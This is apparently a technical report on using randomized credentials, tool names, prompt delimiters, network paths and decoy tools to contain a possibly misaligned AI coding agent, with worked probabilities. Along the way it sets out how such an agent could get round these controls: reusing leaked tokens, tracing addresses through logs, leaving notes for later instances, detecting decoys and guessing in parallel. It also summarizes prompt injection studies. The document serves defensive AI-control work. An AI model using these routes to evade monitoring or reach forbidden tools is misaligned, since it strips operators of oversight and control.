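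Agents add to the number of exposed credentials. GitGuardian found more than 24,000 secrets exposed through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, in its first full year. Over 2025, 3.2% of the code changes that people made with the coding agent Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes, although the gap had closed by December. These exposures are mostly accidental, but a misaligned model could use the credentials, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The example company cannot make other people's credentials expire.

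### Outages, stolen signing keys and copies in logs

Companies leave old credentials in place partly because replacing them can break things. GitGuardian describes credentials copied into several repositories, built into software packages and shared with suppliers, so nobody can be sure what will stop working. Issuing tokens automatically removes the need to search for forgotten copies, but it makes all the agents depend on the issuing service.

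Suppose each of the 200 instances renews its token only when the token expires, and the expiry times are spread evenly. If the issuing service fails for ten minutes, 10/L of the instances lose access, the same fraction that reduced the attacker's chance earlier.

| Token lifetime | Chance that a ten-minute attack finishes | Instances that lose access in a ten-minute outage | Tokens per day for each service |
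|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99% | 1 | 200 |
| 1 hour | 83% | 33 | 4,800 |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 67 | 9,600 |
| 15 minutes | 33% | 133 | 19,200 |
| 10 minutes | 0% | 200 | 28,800 |

Renewing tokens early makes outages less harmful but reduces security. If instances replace a fifteen-minute token after seven and a half minutes, a ten-minute outage interrupts about 67 of them instead of 133. But anyone who copies the latest token has at least seven and a half minutes to use it, and the ten-minute attack finishes 67% of the time instead of 33%. For ordinary coding work, one-hour tokens with a narrow scope seem a reasonable compromise. The company can reserve very short or single-use tokens for rare actions such as releases, where a delay does little harm.

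Configuration mistakes can interrupt work too. In one test by Kenney and colleagues, the trusted component put a key in the wrong part of a request to an economic data service, and the service rejected the request. No secret leaked, but the connection was useless. Like a broken tool, such an error may prompt an agent to look for another way to get access.

The issuing service also becomes the most valuable target. It signs every token with a key, and anyone who steals that key can create tokens for any task. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST explains that attacks with a stolen signing key are much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate. Making tokens expire after an hour offers no protection against this, since the thief can sign new ones.

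*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is draft guidance for US federal agencies that responds to recent attacks of this kind on large cloud providers. It recommends replacing signing keys regularly, limiting which systems trust each key, and giving every token an explicit audience and scope. The example company should also keep its agents from maintaining the issuing service. An agent that controls the service doesn't need to steal the key, and one that can edit task records may be able to get a broader token by changing its assignment.

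Finally, credentials can be copied to many places. Kenney and colleagues trace how a key pasted into a prompt can end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, error messages and the code it writes. GitGuardian studied 6,943 machines infected by malware, most of which build and test code automatically, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. A later instance of the agent could find any such copy. Copies of a one-hour token soon become harmless, but a refresh token or signing key in the same log could let the instance obtain new tokens long after the original task ended.

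## Varying configurations and interfaces between agents

A later instance that finds a working token in a log still has to know which server accepts it and what command to send. The company can vary these details between instances, so that one instance's notes are wrong for another. But some part of the system has to store the mapping between the real names and the random ones, and the protection fails if the agent can use that mapping.

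### Commands that need a key

The clearest precedents are defenses against injected commands, where an attacker inserts instructions into someone else's program. One is instruction set randomization, the scrambling method that Larsen and colleagues describe. Evans and colleagues explain how one implementation, RISE, works. When a program loads, RISE combines each byte of its instructions with a random byte using XOR, an operation that compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Just before an instruction runs, an emulator (software that imitates a processor) XORs it with the same random bytes, which restores the original.

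For example, on an ordinary PC processor, the byte 11000011 is the instruction to return from a function. If the random byte is 01010101, the instruction is stored in memory as 10010110, and the emulator turns it back into 11000011. If an attacker injects a plain 11000011, the emulator turns it into 10010110, which is a different instruction, and the attack usually ends in a crash.

The same idea works for SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a command into a form, and the program pastes it into a query without checking it. Evans and colleagues note that adding random values to SQL commands can prevent this. The program might write "SELECT7391" instead of "SELECT", and a component in front of the database would check the number and remove it. If an attacker types an ordinary SQL keyword, the number is missing, so the component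 rejects the query.

In both schemes, a trusted translator holds the key, and the attacker's text reaches the program without being scrambled. The attacker can still reuse instructions already in the program, because those are scrambled correctly.

An agent's own commands take the legitimate route, so the translator would encode harmful commands along with harmless ones. The precedents therefore apply well to text that reaches an agent from outside, but poorly to the agent's own decisions.

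Keys are also easier to change than names, because only the emulator needs the new key, whereas a company that renames a tool has to tell every agent that uses it. Evans and colleagues report that a system can replace its XOR keys every 100 milliseconds, which increases running time by 14% on average.

### Who holds the mapping

The table lists what the example company could vary for each instance if each one works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network connections.

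| What varies | Who holds the mapping | What the instance has to know | What it can find out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| File paths | The program that sets up the container | The path of its own repository | The contents of any file it can open |
| Host names and ports | A proxy that forwards requests | The addresses of the services it uses | Addresses in code and settings, and whatever answers a scan |
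| The container itself, rebuilt after each task | The software that starts containers | How to reach its own files and services | The layout, if every container comes from one template |
| Tool names, argument formats and command syntax | An adapter between the model and the tools | The current name, purpose and format of each tool it needs | What a tool does, from its description or its behavior |
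| Prompt wording and delimiters | The program that assembles the prompt | The instructions and the delimiters in use | Nothing more, because it already reads them |

The setup program could randomize file paths, for example by putting the billing code in a folder called "/w/7f3a" and recording outside the container which repository the folder holds. A note that gives the billing code's location as "/repos/billing" would then be wrong for the next instance. But the random name does not hide the folder's contents, because an instance that opens it will see files about invoices and customers. Leaving other teams' repositories out of the container would be more effective.

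The company can vary host names and ports in a similar way. A port is a number that directs a request to a particular service on a machine. The company could give the instance the address "k82.internal" and port 41873 for the package service, and have a proxy forward requests to the real server, so the instance never needs the real address. The instance may still find that address, because developers often write addresses into code and configuration files. There are only 65,536 port numbers, so a program can try all of them unless the network limits or reports failed connections.

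### Rebuilding containers

*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying moving target defense to AI services by continually replacing them. The design uses Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines in small groups called pods. A controller deletes each pod after a set interval and starts a new one from the original template. The new pod has a different network address, and anything an intruder left in the old pod's memory or temporary files is gone.

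The design is meant to counter an intruder who has broken into an AI service and wants to stay there. The example company could similarly rebuild the container after each task to stop an instance from leaving an altered program for the next one to run. Rebuilding between tasks would not interrupt anyone.

If the company builds every container from one template, however, each new container has the same paths, tools and software flaws as the old one, and an instance's accurate notes about the old container still apply. The basic version of *ADA* mostly removes what an agent left behind, by rebuilding containers, and does less to make the agent's knowledge out of date, as randomization would.

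By default, *ADA* keeps stored volumes and configuration data when it replaces a pod, so an instance could put its notes there. Instances can also pass messages through shared storage, which makes it harder to keep them from coordinating.

Sheriff and colleagues propose metrics for *ADA*, such as the time it takes to evict an intruder and the effect on uptime, but they report no experiment that uses them and did not test *ADA* against any attacker. Their example of *ADA* replacing a compromised AI server within the interval is hypothetical. They acknowledge that an intruder who steals data immediately may finish before the replacement, that services with stored state are hard to rotate, and that rapid turnover can destroy evidence. To preserve evidence, the company should copy the logs somewhere the agent can't reach before deleting a container. With that precaution, rebuilding after each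 task seems worthwhile for cleaning up, but nobody has shown that it hinders an agent's planning.

### Random delimiters in prompts

Prompts are the only part of an agent's environment where researchers have tested randomization directly on language models. The aim was to stop prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in a web page, email or other outside text. Developers commonly put outside text between delimiters, such as brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside. But an attacker who knows the delimiters can write a closing bracket followed by new instructions, which then seem to come from the operator.

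Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, call their defense polymorphic prompt assembling. For each request, a program picks a random pair of delimiters from a list, puts them around the outside text, and names them in the instructions to the model. The attacker no longer knows which delimiter to imitate. If the list has n pairs and an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with average probability p, the overall chance of success is

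P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)p.

This assumes that the attacker knows the list and that a correct guess always works. The researchers' final list had 84 pairs, for which p averaged at most 5%. If p is 5%, P is about 6.1%, of which correct guesses account for 1.2 percentage points. A list ten times as long would lower P only to 5.1%, because most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that work without the right delimiter.

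To test the defense, Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 attack texts five times each on four models whose task was to summarize any text they received. Llama 3.3 was the most vulnerable, with 8.17% of attacks succeeding, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 4.28%. Fewer than 2% succeeded against either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Success rates also varied a lot by type of attack, and attacks that asked Llama to play a role succeeded 33% of the time.

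It is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from randomness, because the experiments did not compare random delimiters with an equally clear fixed pair. Clear instructions and boundaries evidently matter a great deal. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, the researchers kept the list of delimiters the same and worded the instructions in five different ways, and attack success rates ranged from 21% to 95%. Long delimiters with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" also worked better than short symbols.

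In their follow-up, *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) point out that the list of delimiters is public and that attackers can keep using a delimiter once the model reveals it. They generate a new delimiter pair for every request from the time, a session identifier and a random number. On Llama 3.3, this cut the success rate of one disguised attack from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. The models revealed no delimiters in any of these runs, so the improvement on Llama cannot have come from making leaked delimiters useless. The new delimiters may instead have marked the boundary more clearly.

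Random delimiters protect an agent from outside text, but they don't protect an operator from the agent, because the model has to know the delimiters to obey them. In one of Dorzhiev and Liu's tests, an attack asked the model to repeat its delimiters, and it did so every time under both methods. A misaligned model can also disregard its instructions without breaking out of the delimited text or getting help from an attacker. The defense could still be useful if one instance planted instructions in a file for another to read, but Dorzhiev and Liu caution that someone with access to the logs may be able to reconstruct their delimiters.

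### Working out what a renamed tool does

To rename tools, the company needs an adapter, a program that sits between the model and the tools. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) use one that turns a tool such as "forecast(city, date)" into "function_01(arg_01, arg_02)". The model sees the neutral names, and the adapter converts its calls back to the real ones. They wanted to make agents less dependent on familiar names, so they kept the tools' descriptions. A company that wants to hide a tool must also decide what to do about its description, because a model can use it to identify the tool under any name.

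To test how much names matter, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, replaced the names of actions in 16 environments with synonyms or meaningless symbols and left the descriptions in place. Most models that had not been trained on recorded examples of these tasks handled the new names well. On a simulated shopping site, GPT-3.5 scored 46 with the original names, and 56 and 51 with the two sets of replacements. GPT-5-mini, one of the exceptions, fell from 36 to 1 on the same site with one of the two sets.

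Agents that had trained on such examples were much more fragile. On the shopping site, AgentLM-14B's score dropped from 61 to 4 and 3. Tajdini and colleagues saw a similar drop with a smaller version, from 78.9 to 5.5, when they changed "search" and "click" to "find" and "press". Small models also rely heavily on tool names. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), slightly misspelling the names lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool from 58% to 37%, even though the tool descriptions were intact.

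Further training removes most of the effect of renaming on an agent. After Tajdini and colleagues trained the smaller AgentLM to give consistent answers under different neutral names, it scored 81.0 with neutral names and 76.0 with the synonyms that had made it fail before. A company that randomizes its tool names will probably want to train its own agents this way so that they can keep working, but that would train away the weakness it had hoped to exploit.

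The company could remove the descriptions as well. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn to use tools with anonymous names and no documentation. One part of the benchmark had simple tasks, each with two to four tools. After each attempt at a task, a second model studied the agent's calls and their results and wrote documentation for the next attempt. With this method, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks after an average of 3.4 rounds.

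In another version, the agent had tool descriptions but no information about the arguments. At first GPT-5 completed none of the tasks because it called the tools without arguments. After an average of only 2.7 rounds, it completed 86%, compared with 95% with full documentation.

Tools with subtler differences were harder to tell apart. Hallinan and colleagues gave agents several chess programs that accepted the same input but specialized in different stages of the game. GPT-5 picked the best one 24% of the time without documentation, 40% after learning from earlier play and 64% with full documentation. A release tool is much easier to recognize, because using it publishes a release. The models tested are also weaker than the best current ones, which probably learn unfamiliar tools faster.

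An agent is more likely to try an unknown tool if it expects to gain something from it. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models a long division problem and between 4 and 20 tools that looked identical except for a random letter in their names. One tool gave the answer, and the others did nothing. Qwen3.5 27B found the right tool only 2% of the time, mostly because it did the division itself. When the researchers told it that exactly one tool could solve the problem, it found the tool 60% of the time, and its average number of tool calls rose from 0.2 to 5.6. For Qwen3 32B, the success rate rose from 6% to 85%.

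An instance busy with a billing repair may similarly ignore a tool with a meaningless name. But a misaligned model trying to publish a release has reason to look for the tool, because software companies have tools for this. Its extra calls would at least appear in the adapter's log. Renaming therefore does little to prevent an attack, but it could make one easier to notice if someone reviews calls to tools the task does not need.

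### Renaming the release tool or removing it

Suppose the adapter offers 12 tools to the instance repairing the billing program. The repair needs 11 of them, and the twelfth is "publish_release".

The company first renames this tool to "f_93", choosing the number at random from 1,024 possibilities, and keeps the description "Publishes a version of the program to customers". The new name has 10 bits of entropy for someone who can't see the tool list, but none for the instance, which can. The instance reads the description and calls "f_93", and the adapter converts the call to "publish_release". If the instance has a note from an earlier task to use "f_17", it has to read the list again, which takes a few seconds.

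Removing only that tool's description does not help, because the 11 tools that the repair needs still have theirs and the blank one stands out. If the company removes all 12 descriptions, the instance has log2 12 = 3.6 bits of uncertainty about which tool publishes releases. It would find the right one after 6.5 attempts on average if it tried them in random order and could recognize the result. The repair would also become harder, because the instance would have to identify the tools it needs for that work.

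The company then tries removing the release tool. The adapter gives this instance a list of 11 tools and rejects every other name, so knowing the name "publish_release" from an earlier task doesn't help. The instance also can't infer the function of a tool that isn't listed. The 11 tools can keep their ordinary names and descriptions, so the repair is no harder than before. When the company wants to publish a release, it can give the tool to an instance assigned that task.

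Removing the tool works only if it is the only route to the release server. An instance that can run its own programs could send the server a request directly over the network. The company therefore also has to withhold the release credential and block the connection, and neither step requires a random name.

### Decoys for attacking agents

Once the company has removed the real release tool, it can put a fake one in its place that only raises an alarm. Rassul and Rashid (2026) use this idea in AgentShield, a system that places fake tools and fake credentials in an agent's tool interface and restricts the values that some real tools accept. They designed it to detect agents that have fallen for prompt injection. This kind of alarm goes off whatever the agent's reason for calling the tool, so it might also catch a misaligned model, but that is an extrapolation.

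There is more evidence on decoys against agents that attack from outside. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) described an early system that automatically deployed decoys to mislead such agents. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) reported a larger test, in which misleading text was planted where an attacking agent would read it, such as in files, logs and the messages that services display. Some of the text made valuable machines look uninteresting, some drew the agent toward monitored fakes, and some wasted its time.

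The researchers inserted 249 deceptive texts into 17 kinds of material, producing 4,233 test items, and showed them to three attack agents running on four models. The decoys worked 55% to 67% of the time on average, depending on the model. A decoy counted as working even if the agent did no more than record the false information as true.

They then ran complete attacks against 11 practice machines using PentestGPT, an agent running GPT-4o. The agent attacked each machine three times without decoys and three times with 10 decoys. It broke in on 14 of the 33 attempts without decoys and on none of the attempts with them. The decoys' reported 100% success rate somewhat overstates their effect, because the agent never broke into four of the machines even without decoys, but the results on the other seven are still strong.

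When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave the attacker, GPT-4o, relevant passages from their paper on the defense, the decoys' success rate fell only from 84% to 78%. Explicit instructions to avoid the decoys cut it to 1%, but the agent then also treated 94% of harmless items as traps, so it could hardly attack anything. A majority vote among several detection methods worked better for the attacker, with decoys succeeding 14% of the time and false alarms on 25% of harmless items.

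These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. More recent evidence comes from *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai based on research by Prinos, Brush and Denton. It compares 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than it works on people.

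Decoys are harder to use against an agent inside the company than against an outside attacker. An outsider has no legitimate reason to open any file on a machine, but the company's own instances have to trust what they read to do their jobs, so false text in a log could send an honest instance off on a useless repair. A fake tool is safer if its description gives an honest instance no reason to use it. The wording needs care because models respond strongly to descriptions. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), adding one sentence recommending a tool made two models use it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without the sentence.

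Instances may also learn to recognize a decoy that never changes. If one of them works out that "publish_release" is fake, it can leave a note for the others. Randomization has a clearer purpose here than it does for real tools. The company can give each instance fakes with different names and descriptions without disrupting honest tasks, since those tasks don't need them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues suggest changing decoys during an attack as future work but did not test it. The company would have to keep the list of fakes away from every agent, including any that maintains the adapter.

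## How many alternatives are needed and how often to change them

A fake release tool can catch an agent only if the agent has to search for the real one. The length of that search depends on how many alternatives there are and whether the company changes which one is real in the meantime. If the agent can only guess, adding alternatives helps far more than changing the real one often. But the number of alternatives hardly matters if the agent can look up the real one in a log, and the company may then have to change it within seconds.

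### Guessing with and without changes

Suppose the release server has one of N equally likely addresses and never moves. An agent that tries them one by one never has to repeat a wrong guess. Its chance of finding the server on exactly the third try is the chance of missing twice and then picking correctly from the N − 2 addresses that remain:

(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × 1/(N − 2) = 1/N.

The terms cancel in the same way for every other try, so the agent is equally likely to find the server on any of the N tries. The average number of tries is therefore (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

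If the company picks a new random address after every try, a wrong guess no longer rules anything out. Each try then succeeds with probability 1/N, and the average number of tries rises to N. With 1,024 addresses, that is 1,024 tries instead of 512.5. The company could get almost exactly the same result by choosing one fixed address from 2,048 possibilities, which adds one bit of entropy. Against guessing, even constant change therefore helps no more than adding one bit.

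The company can get most of that bit without moving the server often. If it moves the server after every m tries, the agent needs N − (m − 1)/2 tries on average to find it. With 1,024 addresses and a move after every 100 tries, this comes to 974.5. Moving the server makes even less difference if the agent gets only a few tries. In 50 tries, the agent has a 4.9% chance of finding a fixed server and a 4.8% chance of finding one that moves after every try.

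The agent is certain to find a fixed server within 1,024 tries, but if the server moves after each try, the agent has a 37% chance of not finding it in that many tries.

### Sixteen bits in 216 seconds

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) used a brute-force search to defeat a 32-bit version of address space layout randomization in 216 seconds.

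The researchers attacked a web server running on Linux with PaX. They needed the location of one shared library, which PaX placed at one of 65,536 positions (16 bits of entropy). Each wrong guess crashed a server process, but the server replaced it with one with the same layout, so the researchers could try the positions one by one. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds. The average of 216 seconds corresponds to about 150 guesses a second.

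If the server had chosen a new layout after every crash, the expected number of guesses would only have doubled, from about 32,768 to 65,536. Shacham and colleagues concluded that defenders should add entropy instead of changing the layout more often. They estimated that a 32-bit computer could have at most 20 bits of entropy without major changes to how it manages memory, while a 64-bit computer would probably have at least 40.

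The table compares their guessing speed with that of an AI agent issuing one command at a time. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike estimates that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker (quoted in Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*).

| Entropy | Average guesses needed | Time at 1,500 guesses an hour | Time at 150 guesses a second |
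|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 512 | 20 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 16 bits | 32,768 | 22 hours | 4 minutes |
| 20 bits | 524,288 | 15 days | 1 hour |
| 28 bits | 134 million | 10 years | 10 days |
| 40 bits | 550 billion | 42,000 years | 116 years |

An agent that can write a short program can make more than 1,500 guesses an hour, so the last column is the safer guide. The 10 bits in the running example protect the release server for only a few seconds unless something limits or detects the guessing.

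Developers of the software that Shacham and colleagues attacked disputed how much the result showed. On the security mailing list Dailydave, pageexec (2004), of the PaX project, said the paper contained "some glaring mistakes" but was generally a good overview. A developer of grsecurity, a set of Linux security patches that includes PaX, was harsher in a reply that Eren (2004) quoted on the same list. He objected that the researchers had attacked over a local network, where connecting is about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and that the web server accepted 150 connections at once, which he said other services would not do. He also said that the attackers avoided guessing another 24 bits because of what happened to be in the server's memory, and that an alarm would need fewer than five failed attempts, not thousands, to recognize the attack.

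The objections about speed matter less for the example company, because its instances are already on the local network and 200 of them can guess at once, but the objection about alarms matters more.

Shacham and colleagues doubted that alarms would help. An administrator could hardly respond within 216 seconds, and a program that shut the server down automatically would let anyone take it offline by crashing it. If the alarm went off at ten crashes a minute, an attacker could also avoid it by making nine guesses a minute, and would still find the library in two and a half days on average. But the company can identify each instance by its token, so it can suspend the one that is guessing and leave the server running. It can also set a very low threshold, since an instance repairing a billing program has no legitimate reason to try even five addresses for the release server.

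### What an alarm is worth

Let d be the chance that the company notices a wrong guess and stops the agent before the next one. If the server moves after each guess, every try has three possible outcomes. The agent finds the server with probability 1/N, it misses and the company stops it with probability (1 − 1/N)d, or it misses unnoticed and is back where it started. The chance that it finds the server before the company stops it is therefore

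P = (1/N) / (1/N + (1 − 1/N)d) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)d).

With 1,000 addresses and a 5% chance of detecting each wrong guess, the agent's probability of finding the right address before it is detected is P = 1/(1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 2%. Detection limits the agent to about 20 tries on average. Without it, an agent that kept guessing would eventually succeed.

| Chance of noticing each miss | 100 alternatives | 1,000 alternatives | 10,000 alternatives |
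|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Once the agent is unlikely to succeed, making the list ten times longer reduces its chance of success about as much as making the alarm ten times more sensitive. Moving the server makes almost no difference here, because the agent rarely lasts long enough to benefit from ruling out wrong addresses. In the example, its chance is 2.0% whether or not the server moves.

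The formula assumes that the company stops the agent as soon as the alarm goes off. If stopping it takes five minutes, an agent issuing 1,500 commands an hour can make another 125 guesses, which raises its chance of success from 2% to about 13%.

After the first alarm, the company would do much better to block every instance's access to the release server and investigate than to stop only the instance it caught. If all 200 instances try to find the server and the company stops each one only when it catches that instance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0196)²⁰⁰ = 98%. These figures are calculations that assume guesses are independent and the agent has no other way to learn the address.

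### How one leak defeats a large space

Some attacks on software reuse fragments of a program's own code, so the attacker must know where those fragments are. Randomization can scatter them so thoroughly that guessing is hopeless. But code contains the addresses of other code, so an attacker who learns one address can read the code there and follow the addresses in it to the rest.

In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (2020), Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly an attacker can collect enough code fragments to build an attack in programs such as the web server nginx and the browser Firefox. Their tool starts from one leaked address and collects fragments until it has a sufficient set. They ran it from a random starting address on each page of a program's code and recorded the shortest time. A defender who waits longer than that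 before rearranging the code gives the attacker time to collect the whole set. This upper limit on the re-randomization interval was between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the program.

Every leaked address led to the same fragments. Which address leaked affected only the time needed, which ranged from 2.2 to 5.8 seconds for the set that allows any computation. Ahmed and colleagues therefore advise against using entropy to measure protection from this kind of attack, because it does not reflect how well connected the code is.

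An interval below the limit may still be too long, because some attacks may need fewer fragments and a faster computer would shorten the search. The tool spent only about 15% of its time reading memory and the rest looking for useful fragments, so a better search method would also lower the limit. Ahmed and colleagues timed only the collection of fragments, not complete attacks, and their tests involved no AI agents.

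Programs can change this fast without slowing down much. Shuffler, a tool that continually rearranges a running program's code, slowed eight applications by an average of 3% when rearranging every second and 12% when rearranging every hundredth of a second. Shuffler can work this quickly because only the program itself uses the addresses. If the company moved a server every second, it would have to tell every honest client the new address each time.

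The company's configuration is connected in much the same way as code. A build script may contain the address of the package service, whose settings contain the address of the log server, whose logs contain the address of the release server. An agent that follows these addresses doesn't have to guess, so a release server address with 40 bits of entropy is no harder to find than one with 10.

The company could use the researchers' method to find such trails. It could start test instances from different files, tell them to find the release server's current address, and time them. If the fastest one needs a minute, moving the server every hour will rarely stop an agent that takes this route. In that case, the company should remove the address from the logs, which is easier than moving the server every few seconds.

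### Changing network paths every ten seconds

*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) studied re-randomizing every 10, 20 or 30 seconds on a small emulated company network. The network had an outside attacker, a public web server, an internal application server, a database and an employee's workstation, connected by four switches. At each interval, a central controller randomly chose new paths through the switches for traffic between machines. The machines kept their addresses, and ordinary programs needed no changes.

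The attacker's goal was to copy data from the database, in three scenarios:

- **Software flaw:** The attacker takes over the web server through a flaw, then has to find a way to the application server and from there to the database.
- **Forwarded requests:** The attacker gets the web server to pass requests to the application server, which makes one of those searches unnecessary. This is a deputy attack.
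- **Stolen credentials:** The attacker logs in to the web server with valid credentials, which saves time, but still has to make both moves inside the network.

The attacks followed fixed plans and did not use AI agents. The table gives the reported success rate and average completion time for each scenario.

| Interval between changes | Software flaw | Forwarded requests | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
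| No changes | 100%, 63 seconds | 100%, 43 seconds | 100%, 63 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 54%, 90 seconds | 73%, 63 seconds | 64%, 84 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 36%, 109 seconds | 60%, 75 seconds | 49%, 95 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 4%, 311 seconds | 20%, 210 seconds | 16%, 160 seconds |

Changing the paths every 10 seconds thus appears to cut success to between 4% and 20%, compared with 54% to 73% for every 30 seconds. But these rates are not counts of attacks that reached the database. Farhad and colleagues ran the attacks on the emulated network, but they calculated the success rates from a formula:

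RA(T) = max(0, (T − T_recon − T_exploit)/T).

T is the interval, T_recon is the time the attacker spends on reconnaissance, and T_exploit is the time needed to prepare and take the next step. RA, or reconnaissance accuracy, is the chance that what the attacker learned is still true when they use it. This is the formula for expiring tokens, 1 − a/L, with the attack time split into two parts.

For the software flaw, Farhad and colleagues assumed 3 seconds of reconnaissance and 5 seconds for the next step. With a 10-second interval, RA is (10 − 8)/10 = 20%. The attacker has to make two moves inside the network, so the success rate is 20% × 20% = 4%. Forwarded requests avoid the search for one of those moves, so their success rate is 20%. Stolen credentials save 2 seconds, so RA is 40% and the success rate is 16%. The other rates in the table are calculated the same way.

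The formula assumes that a new path makes everything the attacker knows useless, which is doubtful when the servers keep their addresses. It also assumes that the attack begins at a random moment, although an attacker may be able to choose when to strike. Finally, it assumes 3 seconds of reconnaissance, but scans on the test network took 15 to 17 seconds without path changes and about 20 seconds on most paths with them. With 15 seconds in the formula, no attack would succeed at a 10-second interval, and at a 20-second interval only the attacker with stolen credentials would succeed, 1% of the time. The real success rates could therefore be higher or lower than reported.

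Some effects do not come from this formula. For example, with changes every 10 seconds, copying the data took 13 to 15 seconds instead of 2.5. But even some of the reported scan times look calculated. At all three intervals, scanning the web server takes exactly half as long with stolen credentials as with the software flaw.

The network itself handled the changes well, with no interruptions in ten runs. With changes every 10 seconds, the controller's processor use rose from 7.6% to 14.9% and its memory use from 21% to 37%. Delays between the outside and the web server rose from 5.2 to 9.1 milliseconds, and delays between the web and application servers rose from 1.9 to 4.7 milliseconds. Delays between the application server and the database fell.

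The network could also carry more data, up to 31% more on one path. Farhad and colleagues attribute this to more direct forwarding rules that their controller installed along with the random paths. A company could install such rules without randomizing anything, so this gain isn't a benefit of moving target defense.

### Faster attackers and repeated attempts

The 4% success rate depends on the attacker's speed as much as on the defense. Farhad and colleagues calculated that, at the same 10-second interval, an attacker that needs 5 seconds instead of 8 would succeed 25% of the time, and one that needs 11 seconds would never succeed. To hold the 5-second attacker to 4%, the defender would have to change the paths every 6.25 seconds. Defenders may therefore need to shorten the interval as newer models become faster.

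A low success rate also offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance for each. Fifty attempts at 4% give 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ = 87%. If each attempt takes one 10-second interval, fifty attempts take a little over eight minutes. The reported completion times include the time an attacker spends starting over, and the attacker who uses the software flaw still gets the data in about five minutes on average.

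Alarms help here for the same reason they help against guessing. If the defender catches 5% of failed attempts and then stops the attacker, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 87% to 45%, or to 8% if the defender catches half of them.

A persistent attacker can also overcome changes that interrupt an incremental attack. In the example by Evans and colleagues, an attacker works out a four-byte key one byte at a time. If the defender changes the key after every 100 probes, the attacker has only a 0.09% chance of finishing before each change. But the chance of at least one success reaches 90% after about 252,000 probes. At 1,500 commands an hour, one agent would need a week to make that many probes, while 200 instances in parallel would need about 50 minutes. If the defender changes the key after every 4 probes, 200 instances would need more than 15 years to reach the same chance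 of success.

### How fast AI agents carry out intrusions

A defender may have very little time, based on several measurements from 2026. Columbus reports that in July, a decoy system run by Amazon's cloud business recorded an AI agent completing an entire attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The agent could respond to what it saw in under half a second. Another AI agent, inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organization, switched to a new approach 29 seconds after a security control blocked it.

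After breaking into one computer, criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move to another on the same network, and the fastest took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). These figures cover human attackers as well as AI.

Other intrusions take much longer. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one that took 10 hours but would once have taken weeks, and *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes another that took 72 hours. In all these cases the attackers came from outside, and many of the figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

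The re-randomization interval should usually be compared with how long the attacker needs one particular detail to stay the same, not with the length of the whole attack. An agent may spend ten hours on an intrusion but use each address within seconds of finding it. At 1,500 commands an hour, two commands take about 5 seconds. The table uses the formula 1 − a/L to calculate, for three cases, the chance that the detail stays the same long enough for the attacker to use it.

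| How long the detail has to stay the same | Changes every 24 hours | Every hour | Every 10 minutes | Every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, to find an address and use it | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |
| 12 minutes 42 seconds, the length of the fast attack | 99% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 hours, the length of the slower intrusion | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hourly changes can therefore stop an agent that collects information over a working day and uses it at the end, but even changes every 10 seconds stop only half the attempts to use an address immediately.

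AI agents are less reliable than these speeds might suggest. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from June that tests AI models on simulated networks, found that results varied between repeated runs. The models often missed less obvious ways in, failed at attacks with many steps and set off decoys. Newer models are probably more reliable, and unreliability protects a company less when an attacker can run many copies, since only one has to succeed.

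### Staggered changes and responses to alarms

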